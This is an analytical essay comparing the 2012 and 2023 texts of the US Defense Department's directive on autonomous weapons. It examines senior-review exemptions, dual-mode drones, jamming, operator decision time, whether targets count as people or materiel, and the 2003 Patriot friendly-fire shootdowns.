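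The 2023 text added two requirements that help. Weapons must now work as anticipated against enemies who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", so a test programme that never jammed the link would be hard to defend. AI functions must also follow the department's ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour. If jamming cuts off the operator, only an onboard mechanism, such as a timer or an automatic return, can provide that ability.

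The 2012 rule never covered supervised autonomous weapons, but a lost link can affect their status too. Their design must let operators stop an engagement "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and failures include jamming. A gun tower that keeps firing after a jammer has cut off its distant operator arguably does not count as supervised, and would lose the exemptions that depend on supervision. A tower that ceases fire when its link drops avoids the problem. This has mattered more since 2023, because the local-defence exemption now covers networked weapons located away from the base they defend.

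### Weapons with a switch between modes

Some weapons let the operator choose between selecting each target and leaving the selection to the machine. The 2023 rule on senior review expressly includes weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation", unless an exemption applies. A drone with a mode designed to find and attack people by itself therefore needs senior review, even if its operators always select the targets themselves.

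Users of Anduril's Altius drone reportedly keep the final decision, but under the 2023 text that practice would not exempt the drone from senior review. An assessor would need to know whether the version the department buys has a mode in which it selects its own targets.

A drone that starts choosing targets whenever it loses contact is also a dual-mode weapon, although its own side doesn't control when the mode changes. An enemy could cause the software to start selecting people by jamming the link.

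The flow chart in the 2023 directive states the test more loosely than the policy paragraph, letting a weapon proceed if it is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". A service that bought a dual-mode drone and promised never to use the autonomous mode could answer yes. The drone would still fail the policy paragraph's test, because the unused mode is meant to work autonomously whenever someone turns it on. The paragraph should prevail, since the directive says only that the chart "can help determine" whether a weapon needs review.

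A service that wanted to use the ordinary process would therefore have to remove the mode. It is unclear from the text whether a software lock would be enough. If a unit can lift the lock in the field, the mode is still there for practical purposes, so deleting the code would be much more convincing. An update that gives an existing semi-autonomous weapon an autonomous mode requires senior review unless the new use is exempt. Combatant commanders must also ensure that nobody makes such a change without approval.

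The 2012 text did not mention modes. A dual-mode weapon could still fall under senior review because it was able to select targets by itself, but a service could more easily argue that it intended to use only the other mode.

Read literally, the newer wording requires senior review for some weapons that combine two exempt functions. An example is a ship's gun that intercepts missiles by itself under supervision and, in its other mode, fires at people whom an operator has selected. Two separate guns doing these jobs would both be exempt, but the combined gun fits neither exemption. Its autonomous mode rules out the semi-autonomous exemption, and the local-defence exemption covers only materiel. A more practical reading would match each mode to its own exemption. This would not weaken the protection for people, since the gun never selects them by itself. A service in doubt can ask the department's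 Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which advises on whether a weapon needs senior review.

The table shows the results for an uncrewed weapon that attacks people.

| Behaviour | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks off when the link fails | Ordinary process | Ordinary process |
| Finishes an attack on a person whom the operator had selected | Ordinary process | Ordinary process |
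| Searches for new people when the link fails, as its makers planned | Senior review | Senior review |
| Attacks unselected people when the link fails, because of an unplanned fault | Breaks the design rule, and arguably needs senior review | Probably the ordinary process, but may breach the duty to minimise failures |
| Has an autonomous mode that operators rarely use | Probably senior review | Senior review |

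### Why jamming pushes decisions on board

As a drone flies away from its operator and toward an enemy jammer, the control signal it receives weakens and the jamming grows stronger. In open space, received power falls with the square of the distance from the transmitter. Suppose the operator's transmitter has power *P*ₛ and is *d*ₛ from the drone, and the jammer has power *P*ⱼ and is *d*ⱼ away. With similar antennas on the same frequencies, the ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is (*P*ⱼ/*P*ₛ) × (*d*ₛ/*d*ⱼ)².

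If the operator's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful, and the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer 1 kilometre from it, the jamming is 100 times as strong as the control signal when it reaches the drone. With the jammer at 100 metres, it is 10,000 times as strong. Radios can resist some jamming, for example by hopping between frequencies, but a drone flying towards a jammer near its target is most likely to lose its control link in the last part of the attack.

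Designers thus have a strong reason to put final guidance on board. The Spiderweb drones and the Switchblade 600, both described by Just Security, can keep flying without a link, but only towards a target an operator has already selected. This behavior would satisfy the 2012 rule, so these examples are evidence of pressure to automate the final approach, not to let weapons choose whom to attack.

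That further pressure arises when the link fails before the operator has found a target. A drone that relies on someone watching its video can then do nothing useful, whereas one with recognition software on board could continue the search. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that an autonomous weapon now includes both the drone and the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Such software can run on computers far from the drone, but jamming may cut the drone off from them too. To keep finding targets under jamming, a drone needs at least some of that software on board.

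In the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026, the Pentagon warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The passages that NDTV quotes do not mention jamming. The reason for autonomy affects the design, because a jammed weapon needs to act alone only while its link is down, whereas the need for speed favours leaving the operator out even when the link works.

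Jamming can also be overcome without letting the weapon choose its targets. An optical fibre that unwinds behind a drone carries signals that a radio jammer cannot block, although the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Operators can also select a particular squad before launch, so that the weapon needs no link afterwards. But a squad can scatter during a long flight, so a developer might be tempted to define a specific target group so broadly that the weapon is sure to find someone. The weapon would then have no autonomous mode and would stay in the ordinary process. The 2012 rule had the same loophole, since it allowed a weapon to attack a group that an operator had selected before the link failed.

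## Applying the exemption for defence of bases, vehicles and ships

Because of the local-defence exemption, a ship's gun that picks out incoming missiles by itself usually does not need senior review, although it is an autonomous weapon. The exemption does not cover a drone that picks new people to attack when it loses its link, so that drone needs review.

### The five conditions

In both versions of the directive, this exemption is a single sentence containing five conditions. A weapon that does not meet all five needs senior review unless another exemption covers it.

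| Condition | Question for the assessor | A weapon that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Operator supervision | Can an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable? | A gun tower that nobody can halt once it is switched on |
| Local defence | Does it protect a particular place or craft? | A drone that patrols a whole province for enemy trucks |
| Attempted time-critical or saturation attack | Is it intercepting an attack that is urgent or comes in large numbers? | A missile battery that destroys parked aircraft |
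| Protected place or platform | Are there personnel at the installation or on board the craft? | A gun that guards an unstaffed depot |
| Permitted target | Does it select only materiel (2023), or anything except humans (2012)? | A gun that fires at shells and also at people climbing the fence |

Human Rights Watch mistakenly describes the exempt systems as semi-autonomous, although their operators can only stop an attack. The group accepts that such an exception "may be legitimate" but objects that the directive still allows autonomous weapons to target people after senior review.

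The directive does not define "local" or set a distance for it. A gun with a range of two kilometres is plainly local. A ship's missile that intercepts an attacker a hundred kilometres away is a harder case, though it still protects the ship. It seems best to read the word as describing what the weapon protects. The 2023 text supports that reading, since it allows the weapon to be outside the base it defends.

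The word "intercept" limits the exemption more. Shooting down a rocket on its way to a base is interception, but destroying the launcher before it fires is a strike, even if launch is imminent. A supervised weapon designed to select launchers on its own would therefore need senior review.

The list of protected places does not include a squad on foot, which is neither an installation nor a platform. Read literally, the directive would require senior review for a supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking the squad. But the 2023 text would exempt a gun that defended a robotic supply vehicle moving beside the soldiers.

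The exemption also leaves a gap for cities. Defense One (2015) lists civilian populations, along with ships and bases, among the things countries protect with supervised defences. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* describes Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, as having a completely autonomous defensive mode. An American system used that way over a city would qualify for the exemption only if the city counted as an "installation with personnel", which is a strained reading. A battery guarding a base on the edge of the city would easily qualify, and the same interceptions would protect the residents.

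The last condition, like the operator-selection rule, concerns only the target. When a gun fires at a shell above a crowded base, the exemption still applies even if its rounds or the debris land on people.

### Phalanx, Aegis and the seconds available

Neither version names a weapon, but the wording closely fits systems that were already in service. One is Phalanx, a rapid-firing ship's gun. Its land-based version, often called C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), fires at shells and rockets falling on a base. Another is Aegis, a Navy combat system that links a ship's radar and computers to its missiles and can handle many aircraft and missiles at once. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that Phalanx, Aegis and the Army's Patriot missile system can all, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot.

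CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive modes of this kind. These modes are used against attacks that come with little warning because, CNAS says, a person would not have enough time to respond. How true this is depends on the threat.

The Earth's curvature hides a distant missile that flies just above the waves. If the ship's radar is *h*₁ metres above the sea and the missile is *h*₂ metres above it, the radar can first see the missile at about 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, that is about 28 kilometres. The other figures are assumed round numbers, since real performance varies and much of it is secret. If the missile flies at 300 metres per second and the defenders must destroy it at least 500 metres away to keep the wreckage from hitting the ship, they have about 90 seconds from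 first detection. If it flies at 700 metres per second, they have about 39 seconds.

Ignoring air resistance, a mortar shell's flight time is √(2*R* tan *θ* / *g*), where *R* is the range, *θ* the launch angle and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. A shell fired at 60 degrees from 4 kilometres away takes about 38 seconds to land. If the radar takes 8 seconds to detect it and the gun must hit it at least 500 metres away, about 27 seconds remain to intercept it.

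Let *T* be the time available, *s* the time the weapon needs to track and fire, *h* the time an operator needs to judge one target, and *n* the number of targets. One operator can approve every shot only if *s* + *nh* ≤ *T*. The table shows how many targets the operator could approve if *s* is 10 seconds and *h* is either 10 or 20 seconds.

| Threat | *T* | Approvals at 10 seconds each | Approvals at 20 seconds each |
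|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 m/s, seen at the radar horizon | 90 s | 8 | 4 |
| The same missile, seen only at 8 km | 25 s | 1 | 0 |
| Missile at 700 m/s, seen at the radar horizon | 39 s | 2 | 1 |
| Mortar shell fired from 4 km | 27 s | 1 | 0 |
| Small drone at 20 m/s, seen at 2 km | 75 s | 6 | 3 |

The formula also gives sensible meanings to the exemption's undefined terms, "time-critical" and "saturation". An attack is time-critical if the operator cannot approve even one shot in time, as with the mortar shell and the slower judgment. It is a saturation attack if the operator could approve one shot but not all of them, as with twenty drones arriving together.

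A crew that is awake and has a working radar has time to approve a shot at a single missile seen at the horizon. The claim that people are too slow for missile defence is therefore too broad. It holds when missiles are detected late, when there are many of them, and when a gun is the last line of defence. If the gun reaches 2 kilometres, even the slower missile can be hit for only 5 seconds, so a crew that has not already decided to fire is too late.

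The same arithmetic explains part of a dispute about international rules. According to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that relays the Washington Post, the United States and Russia obtained several deletions from a draft text at UN talks in Geneva in September 2026. One deleted provision would have required a person to verify military targets identified by AI before a strike. A ship under a saturation attack could hardly comply with that, but an exception for intercepting missiles would have solved the problem. The arithmetic therefore does not justify dropping the check for weapons that attack people.

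### What an operator can stop in those seconds

A supervised weapon must let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The same shortage of time limits this safeguard. An operator who needs 20 seconds to decide whether a target is hostile needs about as long to decide whether to stop the gun, so an operator who doesn't have time to approve a shot usually can't prevent it either.

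If time runs out before the operator decides, a weapon that needs approval holds fire, while a supervised weapon shoots. Shooting is the safer default when a ship is about to be hit, but the more dangerous one when the target is a friendly helicopter.

An operator can still limit how often a mistake repeats. If a gun spends 4 seconds on each target and the operator needs 6 seconds to notice an error and press the stop button, the gun will finish one wrong engagement and get halfway through another before it stops. This kind of supervision protects the second or third aircraft in a formation better than the first.

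The directive does not state a standard for deciding whether one wrong engagement is "unacceptable". Its definition of an unintended engagement suggests that some damage is tolerable, because it treats collateral damage as unacceptable when it exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent permit. A defender of the exemption could argue that shooting down one aircraft by mistake is terrible but that losing a ship with hundreds aboard is worse. That is a fair argument for switching the weapon on during an attack, but a much weaker one for running it as a precaution when there is no attack.

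Most of the useful control therefore comes before an attack. The crew can decide when to switch on the automatic mode, which directions the gun may fire in, and how fast and how close an object must be to count as a threat. They can also keep friendly aircraft out of the gun's permitted field of fire. ARI's phrase "under defined conditions" refers to choices like these. The directive's definition of supervision does not mention them, but its general standard of human judgment and its rules on training and doctrine cover them.

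More time does not guarantee a good decision either. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, had minutes to decide whether to fire, but they mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines this case alongside incidents in which Patriot batteries fired on their own side's aircraft. An operator who relies on the system's information about aircraft may approve its mistakes, and one who only supervises is likely to see even less reason to object.

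The definition covers what the weapon must be designed to allow, but does not require anyone to be watching. An assessor looking only at the design could therefore pass a gun whose control room is empty at night. Combatant commanders must use weapons in the manner approved, though, so leaving a supervised weapon unattended would probably breach the directive even if the weapon kept its classification. The definition also does not limit how many weapons one person may supervise. With ten guns firing at once, the 6 seconds in the example above would be optimistic.

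### What the 2023 text narrowed and what it widened

Paul Scharre writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the change from excluding humans to allowing only "materiel targets" left the substance the same. He led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. His examples of permitted targets are aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles, although the people inside a crewed aircraft complicate that example.

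Taken literally, the new phrase is somewhat narrower, because a civilian car driven at the gate is not a human but is not obviously military equipment either. This is the only main change that narrows the exemption.

The other changes widen the exemption. In 2012 the Department of Defense limited it to "static defense of manned installations" and "onboard defense of manned platforms". In practice the gun stood on the base or ship it protected. The 2023 version adds networked defence, in which sensors and weapons in different places share information, and expressly allows a weapon to be located away from the installation it defends.

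Networked defence allows a gun placed several kilometres in front of a base to hit drones before they come near it. It also allows a destroyer to protect a carrier, whereas "onboard defense" in the 2012 wording arguably covered only the destroyer's defence of itself. But networked defence removes a safeguard. Scharre points out that people near a weapon have physical control over it and can, for example, shut it down by hand if it malfunctions. A distant operator can control it only through the network link.

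The gun's surroundings change too. A base usually has a fence and guards, and its staff have some idea of who is inside. A gun on a hill five kilometres away may have farms around it. It is still not allowed to select people as targets, but there are more people it could mistake for something else, and no one is stationed beside it.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels is the largest extension. It covers only supervised weapons used against materiel targets, and the vehicle or vessel must be "operationally deployed". Scharre noticed that the department left out the condition about "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". He gives an Aegis on an uncrewed vehicle as an example of a system that no longer needs special approval.

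A supervised weapon on an uncrewed patrol boat near a hostile coast could shoot down missiles aimed at the boat, as it could for a crewed ship. It could perhaps also attack a radar on the shore that was tracking the boat, since this would be "defending" it and the text does not say that an attack must have begun. Attacking the radar to protect a crewed ship would fall outside the exemption. The rule is therefore looser for boats with nobody on board than for ships carrying sailors. The reason for this is unclear, and it may be a drafting oversight. A careful assessor could read "defending" as implying an actual attack, but the contrast with the directive's preceding sentence weakens that reading.

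Radars and launchers usually have crews near them, so this extension may affect people more than its wording suggests. The weapon may select only the equipment, but the operator supervising it may know little about who is working beside that equipment. The extension also seems to cover an armed robot that defends itself.

### Telling people from drones

Missile-defence weapons can easily be designed not to target people on foot, because missiles and shells move much faster. A sea-skimming missile travels at hundreds of metres per second and a falling mortar shell at well over a hundred, while a runner reaches about ten. Without any software that recognises humans, a gun that ignores everything slower than 50 metres per second will never select a person on foot, and it will ignore nearly every car as well.

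This filter does not work against small drones, because many fly at about 20 metres per second and can hover. A gun that must stop them cannot ignore slow objects, so it has to rely on height, the shape of the radar reflection or image recognition. Height works in flat country, but a person on a roof or a hillside may be higher than a drone flying close to the ground. Image recognition makes mistakes, particularly in darkness, dust or rain.

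The gun would keep its exemption even if it misidentified a person as a drone, because the exemption depends on intended use. To find out whether people are safe, an assessor should therefore ask the developer what feature keeps them out of the target set and how often it failed in tests with people moving near the gun. Paperwork stating that the gun engages "materiel targets" does not provide this information.

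Drones also make the urgency condition hard to apply. In the table above, a lone drone leaves 75 seconds, enough for an operator to approve a shot. If that attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack, the exemption does not cover an automatic response to it. Read literally, the exemption would let a gun pick its own targets when a swarm arrives, but the gun would have to wait for an operator when a single drone does. Many services would find this inconvenient, and some would argue that any armed drone close to a base is urgent, since the term "time-critical" is loose enough to allow that argument.

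These questions are becoming more pressing because the department wants counter-drone weapons quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a system's safety review for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials are to give interim approval so that troops can use the weapon while the longer paperwork continues. In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) reported in November that he had issued a corrected copy of the memo.

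The memo passages that ExecutiveGov reports do not alter the directive's exemptions, and the department said the memo does not change existing rules on operational use. The memo does, however, make the exemption more valuable, because a developer gains more by staying in the ordinary process as that process gets faster. For a supervised gun that has to distinguish drones from people, the ordinary tests and a 10-day legal review may be the only outside checks before troops receive it. There is good reason to hurry, since soldiers also die when they have no defence against drones. But the memo's rule against repeated reviews works best if reviewers treat a move from a desert outpost to a base beside a town as a material change.

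### Non-lethal force that is not aimed at people

In the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, "non-kinetic" roughly means the weapon does not work by hitting its target with a projectile or blast. Jamming a drone's radio is the standard example.

This exemption is broader than the local-defence one because it requires no operator supervision and is not confined to defence. An autonomous jammer that flies into enemy territory and disrupts every radar it finds can follow the ordinary process, even if nobody can intervene. The department presumably accepted this because a mistaken jamming attack usually does less harm than a mistaken missile strike.

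All three conditions have to hold. A launcher that fires rubber bullets is meant to be non-lethal, but its force is kinetic, so it does not qualify even when it shoots at equipment. A laser that burns through a drone's wing is harder to classify. It fires no projectile, but whether destroying an aircraft counts as "non-lethal" depends on whether the word refers to the people at risk or to the damage. A service would do better to rely on the local defence exemption for such a laser and give it a human supervisor.

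Suppose a base installs a loudspeaker that detects anyone near the fence and, without waiting for a guard, directs painfully loud sound at that person. Like the painful beam, it does not qualify for this exemption because it selects people. It does not qualify for the local-defence exemption either, even if a guard supervises it. If the loudspeaker counts as a weapon system, it therefore needs senior review under both versions of the directive.

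A base might install that loudspeaker together with an automatic jammer and a supervised gun that shoots down drone swarms. Only the loudspeaker would go to the senior officials for review, although it is probably the least dangerous of the three and the gun is by far the deadliest.

The rule does not prevent non-lethal force against equipment from hurting people. A jammed drone carrying explosives may fall on a street. The jammer is still exempt because it selected the drone. The people below are protected by testing, the legal review and the care of whoever switches the weapon on, as are people living under a gun's line of fire.

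## Deciding whether a target counts as a person or as materiel

The gun that shoots down drones selects equipment and the loudspeaker at the fence selects people, so both are easy to classify. Many military targets are harder to classify because they are equipment with people inside it, beside it or holding it. For these, the classification depends on how "materiel" is interpreted in the 2023 text and how "selecting humans as targets" is interpreted in the 2012 text.

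### What the two phrases mean

The 2023 glossary does not define materiel but refers readers to the DoD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms, which the department publishes so that all its branches use military terms in the same sense. An edition from the 2010s defines materiel as "all items necessary to equip, operate, maintain, and support military activities", whether for administration or combat, so the term covers field kitchens as well as missiles.

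Older editions named "ships, tanks, self-propelled weapons, aircraft" as examples and excluded "real property, installations, and utilities". The shorter entry drops both lists, but this probably changes little, since a tank is still an item an army needs to equip itself.

Under either wording, an item can count as materiel whether or not anyone is inside it. A bomber is materiel both when it has four people aboard and when it is parked empty in a hangar.

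The definition of materiel comes from military logistics, which deals with keeping American forces supplied. Applying it to targets means reading "military activities" to include the enemy's. That is simple for a regular army but less so for an armed group that fights from pickup trucks and fishing boats.

In 2012 the Department of Defense left "selecting humans as targets" undefined. On a narrow reading, a weapon selects a human only if the target it picks is a person. On a broad reading, it also does so when it picks a vehicle whose occupants the attack will almost certainly kill. The broad reading has some appeal because the exception's obvious purpose is to keep machines from choosing to kill people.

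The narrow reading fits the text better. Selecting a target means deciding what to engage, and a missile that homes in on an aircraft engages the aircraft. Ships' air defences were built to stop crewed aircraft as well as missiles, so drafters who wanted to exempt those defences are unlikely to have excluded one of their main targets. Scharre's examples of permitted targets, which include aircraft, also support this reading.

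Under either wording, a supervised weapon may select a crewed aircraft, boat or military vehicle without senior review if it meets the exemption's other conditions, even though the people inside will probably die. The local-defence exemption requires people at the base or aboard the craft being defended, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone is aboard the attacking craft.

### Working through the hard cases

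It helps to consider whether the weapon would fire at the person and the object separately. An air-defence gun would fire at the same aircraft if it were flown by remote control, and would ignore the pilot walking across a field, so its target is the aircraft. If a weapon fires only when it finds a person together with an object, the object may be how it recognises the person. This test is not in the directive, but it follows the directive's definition of target selection because it focuses on what the weapon is engaging.

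A naval attack boat approaching a ship is materiel, whatever the size of its crew. The harder condition to meet is urgency. If a lookout sees a boat 4 kilometres away travelling at 20 metres per second, the boat will take 175 seconds to come within 500 metres. If the weapon takes 10 seconds to track and fire and an operator needs 20 seconds to judge each boat, the operator can approve shots at eight boats in that time. In these conditions, a single boat is therefore not a time-critical attack, but a dozen boats arriving together are a saturation attack.

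The boat may also look civilian. In October 2000 two men in a small boat full of explosives came alongside the destroyer USS Cole in Aden harbour and killed 17 sailors. One can argue that the boat was materiel, because the attackers needed it for a military attack. But a gun that selected boats of that size and speed would also select harbour traffic and fishing boats.

If a car is driven at a gate, the 2012 wording permits a gun to select it if the attack is urgent. The attack would be urgent if, for example, the car were 200 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second, because it could reach the gate in 10 seconds. Under the 2023 wording, the car must also be materiel. Someone defending the gun's use could argue that a car carrying a bomb is equipment for an attack, just as a missile is.

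That argument works for the bomber's car but not for the gun. The software detects only a vehicle that does not slow down, which could also be a car whose brakes have failed or whose driver has not understood the signs. The exemption depends on what the weapon is intended to select, so an assessor should consider every kind of object that would trigger it. A gun that selects any fast car selects civilian property as well as materiel, so under the 2023 text it should go to senior review.

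A gun programmed to detect and aim at the rifles or rocket launchers that soldiers carry needs senior review under both versions of the directive, because it uses the weapon to find the soldier. It would presumably ignore a rifle leaning against a wall. A developer could describe the gun's targets as equipment, since a rifle is materiel, but accepting that description would make the rule meaningless because nearly every soldier carries equipment.

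The argument is a little stronger for a rocket launcher, since a service might want to destroy one even with nobody near it. But while the launcher is on a man's shoulder, anyone firing at it is also firing at him. Once launched, the rocket is a separate target. Active protection systems, such as the Israeli Trophy that the US Army has fitted to some of its tanks, destroy rockets in flight and can also work out where they came from. A system that automatically fires at the rocket is intercepting materiel, but if it then automatically fired at the person who launched it, it would be selecting a human.

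A mortar counts as materiel, but the crew standing beside it does not. The local-defence exemption does not cover a strike on the mortar, but the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles might. If it does, a supervised weapon on a robotic supply truck could select the mortar, and the weapon's warhead would very likely kill the crew.

The way a weapon finds a mortar helps show whether it is targeting the tube or the crew. Radar can locate the tube by tracking a shell back to where it was fired. A thermal camera that looks for three or four warm bodies around a hot pipe relies partly on the people. An assessor should also consider the warhead, because one that scatters small fragments is better suited to killing a crew than to wrecking a steel tube.

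A building is very probably not materiel, even though the definition no longer explicitly excludes real property, the dictionary's term for land, buildings, structures and utilities. The entry for materiel refers readers to "personal property", the opposite category. The exemption would therefore not let a weapon defending a robotic truck select a house from which someone was shooting.

Real property also includes "equipment attached to and made part of buildings and structures", but not movable equipment. A radar on a truck is therefore materiel, while a similar radar built into a concrete tower arguably is not. The drafters probably did not want the two to have different approval routes. The difference arises because the directive uses a supply term to describe targets, and a service could reasonably ask the directive's working group about it.

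The table shows whether each target meets the condition on permitted targets. A weapon whose target meets this condition must still meet the other conditions of an exemption.

| Target | 2012 local-defence wording | 2023 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Missile, shell or uncrewed drone | Passes | Passes |
| Crewed military aircraft, boat or vehicle | Passes | Passes |
| Civilian-looking boat or car that may carry a bomb | Passes | Doubtful, and fails if the weapon would select any such boat or car |
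| Soldier holding a rifle or launcher | Fails | Fails |
| Mortar with its crew beside it | Passes if the weapon looks for the tube | Passes if the weapon looks for the tube |
| Building | Passes, though buildings rarely attack anyone | Probably fails |

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known deaths of people aboard materiel targets happened during the invasion of Iraq, when US Army Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first directive came more than nine years later, so its rules did not apply.

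On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait fired at a British Tornado jet returning to its base and killed both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery's crew made the decision to launch. They had about a minute, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

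On 2 April a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. The system had falsely reported a ballistic missile. According to later accounts, an officer ordered the crew to prepare the launchers without meaning to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched missiles once the launchers were ready.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published its main findings on Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that batteries lacked a shared picture of the air around them. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks. Iraq fired few missiles, and many friendly aircraft were flying.

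Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles. Suppose every sortie passed within view of a battery and the software mistook one in a thousand for a missile, a rate invented for illustration. That would produce 41 false alarms. Even if the software also recognised all nine real missiles, 41 of its 50 alarms, or 82%, would be false. A system that correctly identifies 99.9% of friendly aircraft can therefore be wrong most of the times it recommends firing.

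If the directive had existed at the time, its distinction between people and materiel would not have triggered senior review of Patriot, because both targets were aircraft, which count as materiel. Requiring an operator to select the target would not have saved the Tornado crew, because an operator did choose to engage it. A stricter rule that exempted only weapons used against *uncrewed* targets would not have prevented the mistakes by itself either, because in both cases the system had classified the aircraft as a missile, which is uncrewed. The task force's findings point to a need for better identification, testing and training, which the directive also requires for exempt weapons.

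### People who are harmed without being selected

A person can die in an attack because a weapon selected them, because they were inside the object it selected, or because they were nearby. Only the first case affects whether a supervised weapon qualifies for an exemption, and the law of war uses different distinctions.

Under the rule of proportionality, the law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Harm to an enemy bomber's crew does not count in that comparison, because they are fighters and therefore lawful targets, but harm to a civilian passenger or a farmer under the flight path does. If the crew bail out of an aircraft in distress, the law protects them during their descent.

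Under the directive, harm to bystanders counts as an unintended engagement if it exceeds any of the limits set by the law of war, the rules of engagement (a commander's orders on when troops may use force) or the commander's intent. A commander who orders troops to accept no civilian deaths therefore sets a stricter limit than the law does.

The 2026 strike near Minab in Iran shows how these categories can overlap. According to NDTV, the Pentagon announced an investigation after a strike on an elementary school beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base killed an estimated 120 children. If the attackers aimed at the base, the children were bystanders, and the question is whether the attackers should have expected such harm and called off the strike. If someone mistook the school for part of the base, the attackers selected the wrong object. Either would be an unintended engagement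 under the directive, but an assessor could not tell from either whether the weapon was autonomous or needed senior review.

In 2023 the Department of Defense added to its 2012 review criteria a requirement that senior officials verify, before formal development, that a weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". This check is part of the senior review, so it does not apply to a supervised gun that goes through the ordinary process. The gun still needs a legal review, in which lawyers can assess whether troops can use it lawfully at all. They cannot settle proportionality in advance, because that depends on who is nearby when the gun fires.

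An enemy can also try to cause such deaths. In a letter about the directive, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon was balancing rapid adoption against foreign manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". He also asked what protects civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether adversaries hope to use incidents with autonomous weapons to make the United States lose access to bases and airspace there. An enemy could exploit a rule based on objects: if a gun selects anything that moves and reflects radar like an attack drone, the enemy can try to make a civilian aircraft look like one.

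### Mines

Mines are the clearest example of a weapon that attacks people without anyone choosing them, and both versions of the directive exclude them. The directive does not define "mine", but the department's dictionary describes a land mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground that explodes through the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person or vehicle. An anti-personnel mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and nobody supervises it once it is laid, so it would plainly not qualify for the exemptions if they applied.

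The exclusion makes sense administratively, because mines already have their own rules. The United States has not joined the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, but it has accepted an older protocol that requires such mines to destroy or deactivate themselves unless they lie in a marked and guarded area. President Trump loosened US policy on anti-personnel mines in 2020. In June 2022 the Biden administration limited them to the defence of the Korean Peninsula, although it agreed in 2024 to send some to Ukraine. In December 2025 Hegseth reportedly rescinded the 2022 policy and ordered a new one with fewer limits on where troops may use mines. Anyone assessing a mine should therefore check for the new policy rather than rely on the 2022 text.

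The 2022 policy was stricter than Directive 3000.09 in one respect. It ruled out using the simplest victim-triggered weapon almost everywhere, while the directive let senior officials approve a far more capable weapon that selects people as targets.

New designs could make the boundary important. For example, a small drone might land on a roof, switch off its motors and explode when its camera detects a person in the street. It would arguably fit the dictionary's description of a mine, because it is a munition that sits on a surface and is set off by a person's presence. If it counted as a mine, it would be exempt from the whole directive, not just from senior review, even though it selects people.

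The drone is better classed as an autonomous weapon. It can fly to its position, search and perhaps move again, and its image-recognition software does more than a tripwire. The directive also expressly covers guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", but this provision can conflict with the exclusion for mines. The US Navy's CAPTOR, a Cold War naval mine, released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine, so it was both a mine and a launcher for a guided munition. The directive does not specify which provision takes priority for a land weapon built the same way. If the launcher counts as a mine but its munition does not, the directive should still cover the munition because it selects a person as its target.

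### Whether the rule should look at the object or the people

The main practical argument for a rule based on objects is that machines recognise equipment more reliably than they can tell which people they may attack. A missile has a distinctive speed and path, and a tank has a characteristic shape and heat pattern. Whether a person may be attacked depends on facts that sensors detect poorly, such as whether he is a civilian, wounded or trying to surrender. A tank's status can change too, if its crew surrenders or the enemy paints a red cross on it, but this happens less often.

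Such a rule is also easier to apply, because a ship's crew often cannot tell in the seconds before an impact whether an aircraft has a pilot. If the exemption ended whenever someone was aboard, assessors would need to know how well each weapon detected occupants, and an enemy might put a person on board to try to protect an attack.

Uncrewed threats have strengthened the argument, because the more attacks come from drones and missiles, the fewer people die when an automatic defence works properly. Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026, as described by ExecutiveGov, requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. An officer who refuses a request to use one must sign an explanation. Treating delay as a danger is reasonable when the target is an uncrewed aircraft carrying explosives.

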